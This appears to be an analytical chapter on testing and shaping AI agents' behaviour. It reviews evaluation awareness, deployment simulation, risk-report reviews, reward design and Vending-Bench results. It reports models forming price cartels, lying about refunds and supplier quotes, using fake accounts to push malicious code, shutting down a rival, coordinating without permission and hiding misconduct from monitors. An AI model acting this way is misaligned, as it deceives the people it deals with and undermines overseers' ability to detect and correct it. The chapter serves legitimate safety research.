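OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. An agent may treat a warning in a test as part of a puzzle to solve, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that the model's idea of what the test measures partly explains the gap. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for comparing models than for estimating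 how often they would ignore a warning.

Models' awareness of being tested also makes it harder to judge whether they have improved. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test caused this. If awareness is the reason, the improvement should shrink when researchers make the newer models less likely to suspect a test.

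### What agents say to different audiences

An agent can also change its answers depending on who will read them, even when it doesn't suspect a test. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave a public answer, which the other agent saw, and an off-the-record answer, which its instructions described as confidential. Only the public answer entered the conversation history.

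In some conditions, one agent had a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a grant application that depended on the other agent. In others, the added background strengthened the position that suited the agent's own role. A baseline condition had no added background. No agent was told to agree or to persuade. Each of ten models faced three decisions under five conditions, with five repeats, for 750 runs.

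The table shows how often the public and off-the-record decisions of the agent under pressure differed.

| Model | Baseline | Pressure from past dealings | Pressure from expected dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 5% | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12% | 31% | 0% |
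| MiniMax M2.7 | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 9% |

On average, the agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 39.9% of turns under pressure and 2.8% at baseline. They differed in 0.5% of turns when the added background supported the agent's own position, so extra text alone does not explain the increase under pressure. The other agent, which was not under this pressure, almost never gave two different decisions. In one run, the agent under pressure publicly supported a promotion to honour its sponsor's influence, but stated off the record that the evidence was insufficient.

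The reported standard error of 1.3 points appears to treat all 1,500 turns under pressure as independent, although each run contributed five turns with a shared history. Correcting for this could slightly more than double the standard error, but it would still be far too small to explain the gap. The average is less informative than the differences between models, because a different set of ten models could have produced a very different average.

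Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not claim that the off-the-record answer is what the agent really believes. A powerful sponsor and a promise of confidentiality are familiar story elements, and the model may be continuing such a story. Either way, a test that records only what an agent tells its colleagues could miss an objection it would have raised in private. The agents only talked, however, so the study does not show whether their actions would differ as much.

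### Tests built from real use

One way to make a test resemble deployment is to build it from records of deployment. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. The company takes users' conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. It uses the rates of unwanted behaviours in the new replies to predict the rates in real use, then checks the predictions after release.

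*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 12 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 8 or 18, and half of the predictions were further off than that.

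*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares its simulation with a simpler forecast that assumes nothing changes from the previous model. Where a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would still occur about 11% of the time. The simulation also beat tests built from deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases compared.

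The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* overstates the evidence when it says that the model does not realise it is in a test. The evidence indicates only that the model suspects it is being tested about as often in this test as in real use, and far more often in conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change what they see next. If the agent in the replay runs a test that the original agent never ran, OpenAI has another language model make up the result from a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls. If that result lists 209 tests after an earlier one listed 212, the agent may realise that the environment is artificial. OpenAI acknowledges that such inconsistencies can affect behaviour and that it has to keep checking the predictions against live use.

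Rare acts are hard to predict even with perfect replays. If an act occurs once in 20,000 replies, 100,000 replays will contain about five cases. A tester who finds exactly five can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is between about 1.6 and 11.7 per 100,000. OpenAI therefore also uses auditor agents that keep altering a task to find failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records, but their searches do not measure how often such acts occur in ordinary use.

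Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's chatbot conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could predict behaviour in deployment using WildChat, a public collection of real ones. Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. WildChat is less useful for predicting how agents use tools, because it consists of chats.

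### Lessons from research on apes

Even a test that predicts behaviour well can mislead people about what causes that behaviour. In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach apes human language, and some reported remarkable success. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones the teacher had just made.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) see similar mistakes in research on scheming, meaning the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they criticise the research for relying on anecdotes and description, attributing human traits too readily and lacking a strong theory. Measuring how often misconduct happens takes more than a striking transcript, and identifying its cause requires a control condition that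 removes the supposed cause. The word "scheming" also assumes intent, which the experiment was supposed to test.

Shapira and colleagues reply, in defence of *Agents of Chaos*, that a single case can establish that a failure is possible. That is enough when a company needs to know whether a safeguard can fail, but it does not support claims about frequency or motive. Describing agents in terms of intent can also be useful if it leads to predictions that might be false, as in the peer-preservation test that replaces the peer's weights with a database.

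Several 2026 studies meet much of the criticism. Vaid's experiments on cheating, Cahyono's on shared rule-breaking, and the judging experiment by Lynch and colleagues all had control conditions, although Lynch and colleagues' other three scenarios are closer to case studies. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues included two kinds of control and state that words such as "strategic" describe patterns in the output, not humanlike motives. The independent replication of the peer-preservation study did the most to test a label that implies a mental state, by replacing the AI peer with a human employee.

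Emergence World is the most open to the criticism, because it has detailed results from only one run per world. The lack of theory is harder to fix. The pricing game and the majority-force equation show what progress would look like, because it is clear in advance which results would count against them. Most studies of misconduct still have no comparable theory.

### Three behaviours in tests and in deployment

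Test evidence is more convincing when the same behaviour also appears where nobody tried to produce it. The table compares three group behaviours.

| Behaviour | In tests | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over shared resources | Seen | Seen, according to Anthropic, but without a published rate |
| Unsanctioned coordination | Seen | Seen on real systems, but during a company's own tests and training |
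| Price collusion | Seen in simulated markets | Seen with older pricing programs, but the evidence on language-model agents is experimental |

Conflict is the behaviour best supported by evidence from both tests and real use, because Anthropic designed its experiment with incompatible orders after seeing similar behaviour in real use. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes another test, in which Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Without a rate from real use, nobody can check whether these tests overstate how common conflict is.

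Unsanctioned coordination is harder to classify. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can coordinate this way without a plan to do so, but it doesn't show that customers' agents do, because the attacking agents were taking a test. OpenAI's tests for its GPT-6.2 models now check whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests would detect an agent that accepts an assignment from a message board, but could miss the agent that set up the board.

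The lack of reported real-world cases of price collusion involving language-model agents is weak evidence that none have occurred. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, and each seller sees only its own agent's reasoning, so an investigator would need logs from several sellers.

### Outside scrutiny of a risk assessment

Developers make the same inference from tests to deployment when they judge whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly on the basis of the company's alignment assessment, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. It also raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

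A clean assessment is reassuring only if the tests would probably have caught a misaligned model, as Redwood Research argues. Let p be the chance of misalignment before testing and c the chance that the tests catch it. If an aligned model always passes, the chance of misalignment after a clean result is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

If there is a 10% chance that a model has an unwanted behaviour before testing, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1% when the tests have a 90% chance of catching the behaviour, but only to about 5% when they have a 50% chance. A model that recognises the tests and behaves well in them makes them less likely to catch the behaviour, and the developer may not know by how much.

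METR had raised this problem in March in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low. Its main disagreement was over the alignment assessment, which it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), carried out for METR in October, examined the August argument. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible, since readers who doubt the tests may still accept the conclusion on other evidence, such as limits on what the models can do undetected.

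Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but cannot discover a failure that Anthropic's tests missed.

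METR had far more access when it reviewed a different section, on automating AI research, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With comparable access for misalignment, reviewers could estimate c themselves by running Anthropic's tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave, including some trained to behave well whenever they suspect a test, and counting how many the tests catch.

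## How agent behaviour can be shaped

A developer whose tests catch an unwanted behaviour can change the model's training, the agent's instructions, or the rules of the setting where the agent works. Zhang and colleagues sort changes to training and instructions using the Fogg Behavior Model, a theory of how people's behaviour changes. In this theory, a person acts only when ability, motivation and a trigger are present at once. For example, someone who can run five kilometres and wants to may stay in bed if no alarm goes off.

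### Ability, motivation and a trigger

Zhang and colleagues link an agent's ability to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. They link its motivation to later training, which rewards some actions or gives examples of them, and they treat a prompt as the trigger.

Separating these parts shows what a low rate of misconduct depends on. Suppose the online shop's agent lacks the database password in 10% of runs, can open private files in half of those, and searches them in 40% of the cases where it can. The share of runs in which it searches private files is then

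0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%.

Locking the files or always supplying the password would reduce the searches to zero, but neither would change the agent's 40% chance of searching when the password is missing and the files are open. In another shop, where all the files are open and the password is missing in half of the runs, the same agent would search the files in 20% of runs.

The analogy with people is loose because a single change to an agent often affects more than one of the three parts (ability, motivation and trigger). Zhang and colleagues class prompts that set a goal as triggers, although a goal is closer to a motivation. Their motivation category includes studies in which rewarding good reasoning steps made models more accurate at mathematics, which is a gain in ability. The scaffold has no clear place in the scheme, yet it can take away an ability that the model gained in pre-training,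 for instance by locking files. An agent can also receive its goal and its trigger in the same sentence, whereas a person usually has the motivation before the trigger occurs.

### What a reward can detect

When developers train a model on human preferences, people compare pairs of trajectories. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each trajectory a score r that predicts their choices:

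P(people prefer A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If trajectory A scores 2 points more than trajectory B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The agent's model then learns to produce high-scoring trajectories, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Zhang and colleagues call training with a reward model internalised motivation, and they call methods that skip the reward model extrinsic. The labels come from a theory of human motivation and fit models poorly. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known method without a reward model, starts from the same objective and optimises it more directly. Both kinds of training change the model itself, and the change remains when the rewards stop.

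Rewarding an agent for the outcome can shape its behaviour differently from rewarding it for the steps it takes. Suppose one agent persuades a supplier to take $50 off by ordering more, and another gets the same discount by inventing a rival's quote. A reward based on the money saved would be the same for both. A reward for each step could penalise the invented quote, but only if the grader recognises it as invented.

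### Business training that also taught dishonesty

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Its score is its final balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

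Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misaligned behaviours in Vending-Bench 2.

Andon Labs found no lies about refunds or attempts to control competitors, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case, it agreed to coordinate and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. Anderson's claim that the behaviours disappeared is therefore a little too strong. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the business training. A cleaner test would train the same model twice, with and without it.

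The change also made the model worse at dealing with suppliers. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did after negotiating. With both models on their maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 ended with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

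Part of this gap probably comes instead from how much reasoning Opus 4.8 wrote. On the maximum setting, it wrote about five times as much as Opus 4.7, so the scaffold had to condense Opus 4.8's memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. On a lower setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 had on maximum, and ended with $5,787. That is 47% less than Opus 4.7's balance, compared with 73% less when both were on maximum.

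Removing the training against hostile agents may also have made Opus 4.8 easier to deceive outside the simulation. Anthropic found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, but reports that additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, identifies the removed training as the likely cause. This is the commentator's inference, but it is plausible, since an agent that has practised against hostile agents has more reason to distrust what others write.

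### Rewards for working with other agents

An agent that works with others can be rewarded for the group's result, for its own contribution, or for doing better than the rest. Suppose agents A and B write code worth 100 points, and a grader credits A with 40% of it. A could share a useful finding, which would raise the total to 110 points but reduce its share of the credit to 35%. It could claim some of B's work, which would raise its share to 50%. Or it could join B in cheating, which would raise the total to 110 points and leave the shares unchanged. The table shows how each choice would change A's reward.

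| | Reward is the total | Reward is A's credited share | Reward is A's lead over its colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a finding | +10 | −1.5 | −13 |
| Claim a colleague's work | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Join in cheating | +10 | +4 | −2 |

A developer wants a reward with a plus in the first row and a minus in the other two, but none of the three rewards has this pattern. Rewarding the total encourages sharing but also encourages joint cheating. Rewarding A's lead discourages joint cheating but encourages A to withhold help and take credit for work it did not do.

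Anderson expects similar problems as developers train agents for larger tasks. Training agents as subagents may teach them to defer to any agent that gives orders. If their messaging is also limited, they may learn a shorthand that people cannot follow. Rewards for individual contributions encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, and agents may hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. Competition may teach agents to exploit or seek power over one another.

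Most of this is prediction. OpenAI suspects that subagent training contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they had similar training. Anderson would be less worried if the behaviour came mainly from subagent training than if agents had learned it as a general way of completing tasks. Developers could change subagent training directly, but a general strategy might return whenever working together helps an agent succeed.

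External tests of Opus 4.8 with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, weakly suggest that deference matters. In a light review of the transcripts, the testers found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour related to AI safety measures, and in that case the model was following instructions from another AI system. A developer could test whether subagent training increases such obedience by giving identical instructions from another agent to versions of a model with and without that training.

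### Changing the instructions

Instructions are easier to change than training and can be adapted to each job. Anthropic tested their effect with computer tasks that it had made impossible, such as labelling a GitHub issue that does not exist. The agent should report the problem, but an overeager agent may create the issue, label it and say nothing. Anthropic ran the tasks with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged such initiative. Opus 4.8 was less overeager than earlier Claude models under every prompt, and discouraging prompts reduced its overeagerness further, so training and instructions can each reduce this behaviour.

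Assigned roles have had mixed results. In Anthropic's game-building groups, adding a list of teams or a chief executive made little difference. The chief executive could assign work, but the role did not improve its understanding of what makes a game playable. All the games were bad, however, so the comparison could have missed a benefit that appears only when agents come closer to succeeding.

By contrast, the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments substantially improved the sepsis programs, perhaps because the role came with extra permissions as well as a title. The two studies used different tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could give one group a safety lead without the extra permissions and another group an agent with the permissions but no title.

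Instructions can also leave agents to guess what is allowed. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the rules did not explicitly forbid price coordination, and it joined a cartel. In another, it guessed that collusion was against the rules and declined. An explicit ban would remove the guesswork, but agents might not follow it, because it would conflict with the simulation's instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. In *BAITBENCH*, an explicit rule did not reduce the DeepSeek model's cheating.

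The instruction to maximise the balance also makes the training results harder to interpret. It may explain part of the misconduct in every model, though not the differences between models that received the same instruction. Running the simulation again with an instruction to make money honestly would show how much dishonesty remains. The original version would still be useful, because some real owners will write equally careless instructions.

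### Rules, records and penalties

Training and instructions act on individual agents, while institutions such as courts, markets and professional reputations can influence agents with different developers and owners. Anthropic argues that human institutions work largely by changing what people gain from honesty, without making anyone a better judge of the truth. Most similar institutions for agents are still proposals.

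| Institution | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared forum | Agents agree on common rules | Proposed for the overloaded job queue |
| Reputation | Past lies make future dealings harder | Proposed |
| Lasting identity | A record stays with the agent that earned it | Needed for reputation to work |
| Penalties | Breaking rules stops paying | Tested in the checking game |
| Referral to a person | Someone with authority settles a conflict | Some agents asked for it in Anthropic's conflict experiment |

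A forum makes it easier for agents to coordinate, whether or not people want them to. Agents could use one to share a limited resource, but selling agents with a private channel used it to set minimum prices. If the agents' owners can read the forum, they may be able to detect an explicit agreement, but there is no such agreement to detect when sellers simply match the prices on a public board.

Reputation depends on identity, and software can change its identity more easily than a person can. Suppose a selling agent gains €500 by cheating a buyer. If the fraud stays on its record, the agent loses future trade worth €2,000, so it is worse off for cheating. But if it can open a new account for €20 that buyers trust as much as the old one, it gains €480. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.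 Agents can therefore share an account or use several each.

Linking each account to a verified owner would make new identities harder to create, but it would also reduce privacy and make it harder for new sellers to enter the market. Even then, a good record may predict little about an agent's behaviour after its owner replaces the model or rewrites its instructions. The record would have to include such changes, and buyers would have to decide how much weight to give the agent's earlier reputation.

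Penalties have the best experimental support, although the evidence comes from the checking game, not a market. In Cahyono's experiment, naming the violation made a penalty more effective, but even then only one of the three models broke the rule much less often.

In a market, the expected penalty also has to exceed the profit. If a cartel earns each kettle seller an extra €400 a day and an inspector has a 5% chance of catching it on any day, the fine for each day's collusion must exceed €400 / 0.05 = €8,000. With a smaller fine, a seller that cared only about profit would still expect to gain by colluding.

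Vending-Bench Arena has a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 considered the risk of being reported before it joined the cartel. But cartel members have little reason to report one another, because they all profit from the cartel. Competition authorities therefore often spare the first member to confess from punishment. Researchers could test the same rule by running the Arena with and without it, while also varying how often a report leads to a fine.

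Andon Labs reports that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning usually mentioned possible punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. Stated reasons may not be the real causes of behaviour, but if they are here, we would expect Opus 4.8 to collude more when it learns that nobody enforces the rules, and Sonnet 4.5 to change less.

Referring a decision to a person is most useful when the agents' orders conflict and no agent has the authority to choose between them. Agents given a tool for reaching a person might not use it. Their requests would also have to reach someone with time to answer, because agents that wait hours for a reply may go back to fighting over the server.

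### From a test to a training signal and back

Behavioural tests can guide changes to training. A tester first confirms that an unwanted behaviour occurs, then varies the setting to find its cause. The developer then rewards a better response, penalises the unwanted one, or removes the training that encouraged it. Finally, the tester tests the new model in settings not used in training.

Penalties can make misconduct harder to find. Suppose a lie earns the agent 10 points, and a detector that catches it takes away 30. If the detector catches a clumsy lie half the time, the lie is worth

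10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 points on average.

If it catches a subtle lie only 20% of the time, that lie earns 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +4 on average. Honesty earns 0 in this example, so the training favours subtle lies over both honesty and clumsy lies.

If a lie detector catches a smaller share of an agent's lies after training, its count will exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the agent lied in 100 of 1,000 runs before training, and the detector caught 50 of them. After training, the agent lies in 60 of 1,000 runs, but the detector catches only 6. Detected lies have fallen by 88%, while actual lies have fallen by 40%. Checking a random sample of runs against other evidence, such as payment records, could reveal the difference.

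Anderson warns that if misconduct still earns a high reward in multi-agent training, adding another model as a grader pushes agents to misbehave more subtly or to help one another hide it. They might develop coded messages that a monitor cannot recognise. A monitor may create some of this pressure even if it plays no direct part in the reward. Anderson gives no experiment to show how strong the effect is.

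Anthropic's change to Opus 4.8 largely avoided this problem because it removed training exercises that had encouraged dishonesty, which created no new incentive to hide lies from a detector. The model also lost some of the skill that those exercises had taught. When the same exercises teach both a useful skill and misconduct, a developer that wants to keep the skill has to find a way to grade how the agent earns its profit.

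Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards earlier models. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also lied to suppliers about having competing quotes, which makes a real change in behaviour more likely.

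Two results for Claude Opus 5 show why a retest needs unfamiliar settings. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published results that suggested otherwise. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model earned a record average of $11,182 while making up bids from suppliers. Both results may be accurate, because an audit that covers many kinds of situation can find little deception overall and still miss how an agent behaves in a long competition where lying is profitable.

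Even small changes to a test can affect its results. Voelcker and colleagues (2024), cited by Cherep, Singh and Maes, found that the same learning algorithms ranked differently on two apparently equivalent versions of a task. A retest should therefore change more than the names and prices in the original scenario. If an agent learned not to invent quotes when buying drinks, a tester might use a salary negotiation or a grant application.

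Developers also have to keep some graders out of training, because a grader used in training can no longer provide independent evidence that the training worked. Anthropic scores transcripts for how well the model follows different parts of its constitution, and says these parts are concrete enough for the graders to provide a direct training signal. Claude Opus 4.7 scored Opus 4.8's transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model may score well because it reasons like its grader, though it doubts that this explains much of the result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* is more critical, arguing that judges similar to the model, evaluation awareness and doubtful measures make some of the card's conclusions too reassuring.

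Opus 4.8 also sometimes reasons about what a grader might want. Anthropic found this rare and saw only modest effects on behaviour, but considers it a trend worth watching. If such reasoning became common, it could undermine both the training and the retest.

### Cooperation, caution and collusion

Customers want agents that cooperate well, resist exploitation and do not collude. The Vending-Bench results suggest that these qualities are hard to combine with current training. Opus 4.7 bargained hard but lied, while Opus 4.8 was more honest but fell for scams. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 earned more and broke 11 agreements with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Opus 5 waited a week to tell Kimi K3 that it had abandoned their agreement, and during that week Kimi K3 faced low-price competition from both rivals. If the agreement was to keep prices high, breaking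 it helped customers even though Opus 5 did so dishonestly.

Honesty and commercial success are not necessarily incompatible. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited Andon Labs' results to say that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison, but a single honest winner is enough to show that success in this simulation does not require lying. An agent can also resist a scam without lying, by checking whether a supplier exists and comparing prices.

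Collusion is hard to distinguish from cooperation because both can involve the same messages and promises. Two agents that agree to divide up a programming task help their owner, while two that agree to divide up a town's customers harm those customers. An agent that has learned to always accept or always refuse proposals to work together will get one of these cases wrong.

One remedy would be to include the people outside the agreement in the reward. In the kettle market, three sellers that charge €20 instead of €10 each gain €400, while the 120 customers together lose €1,200. If an agent's reward is its own profit plus w times the customers' gain or loss, the high price is worth

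400 − 1,200w.

This is negative when w is above one third, so the agent no longer gains from the agreement. But w must also stay below 1, because above that the agent would gain by giving the kettles away. With eight sellers, each one's share of the profit is smaller, so a w above one eighth is enough. A training simulation can calculate the customers' loss exactly, but in a real market someone would have to estimate it.

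Testers could check for all three qualities with pairs of situations. In one pair, an agent would receive the same proposal to coordinate, first where it saves both owners money and then where it makes their customers pay more. In another, a supplier would make the same offer, first with references the agent can confirm and then with false ones. The agent should accept the first version in each pair and refuse the second. Its developer should report how often it does so in each of the four situations, because an agent that refuses everything would look safe if the developer reported only the refusals.
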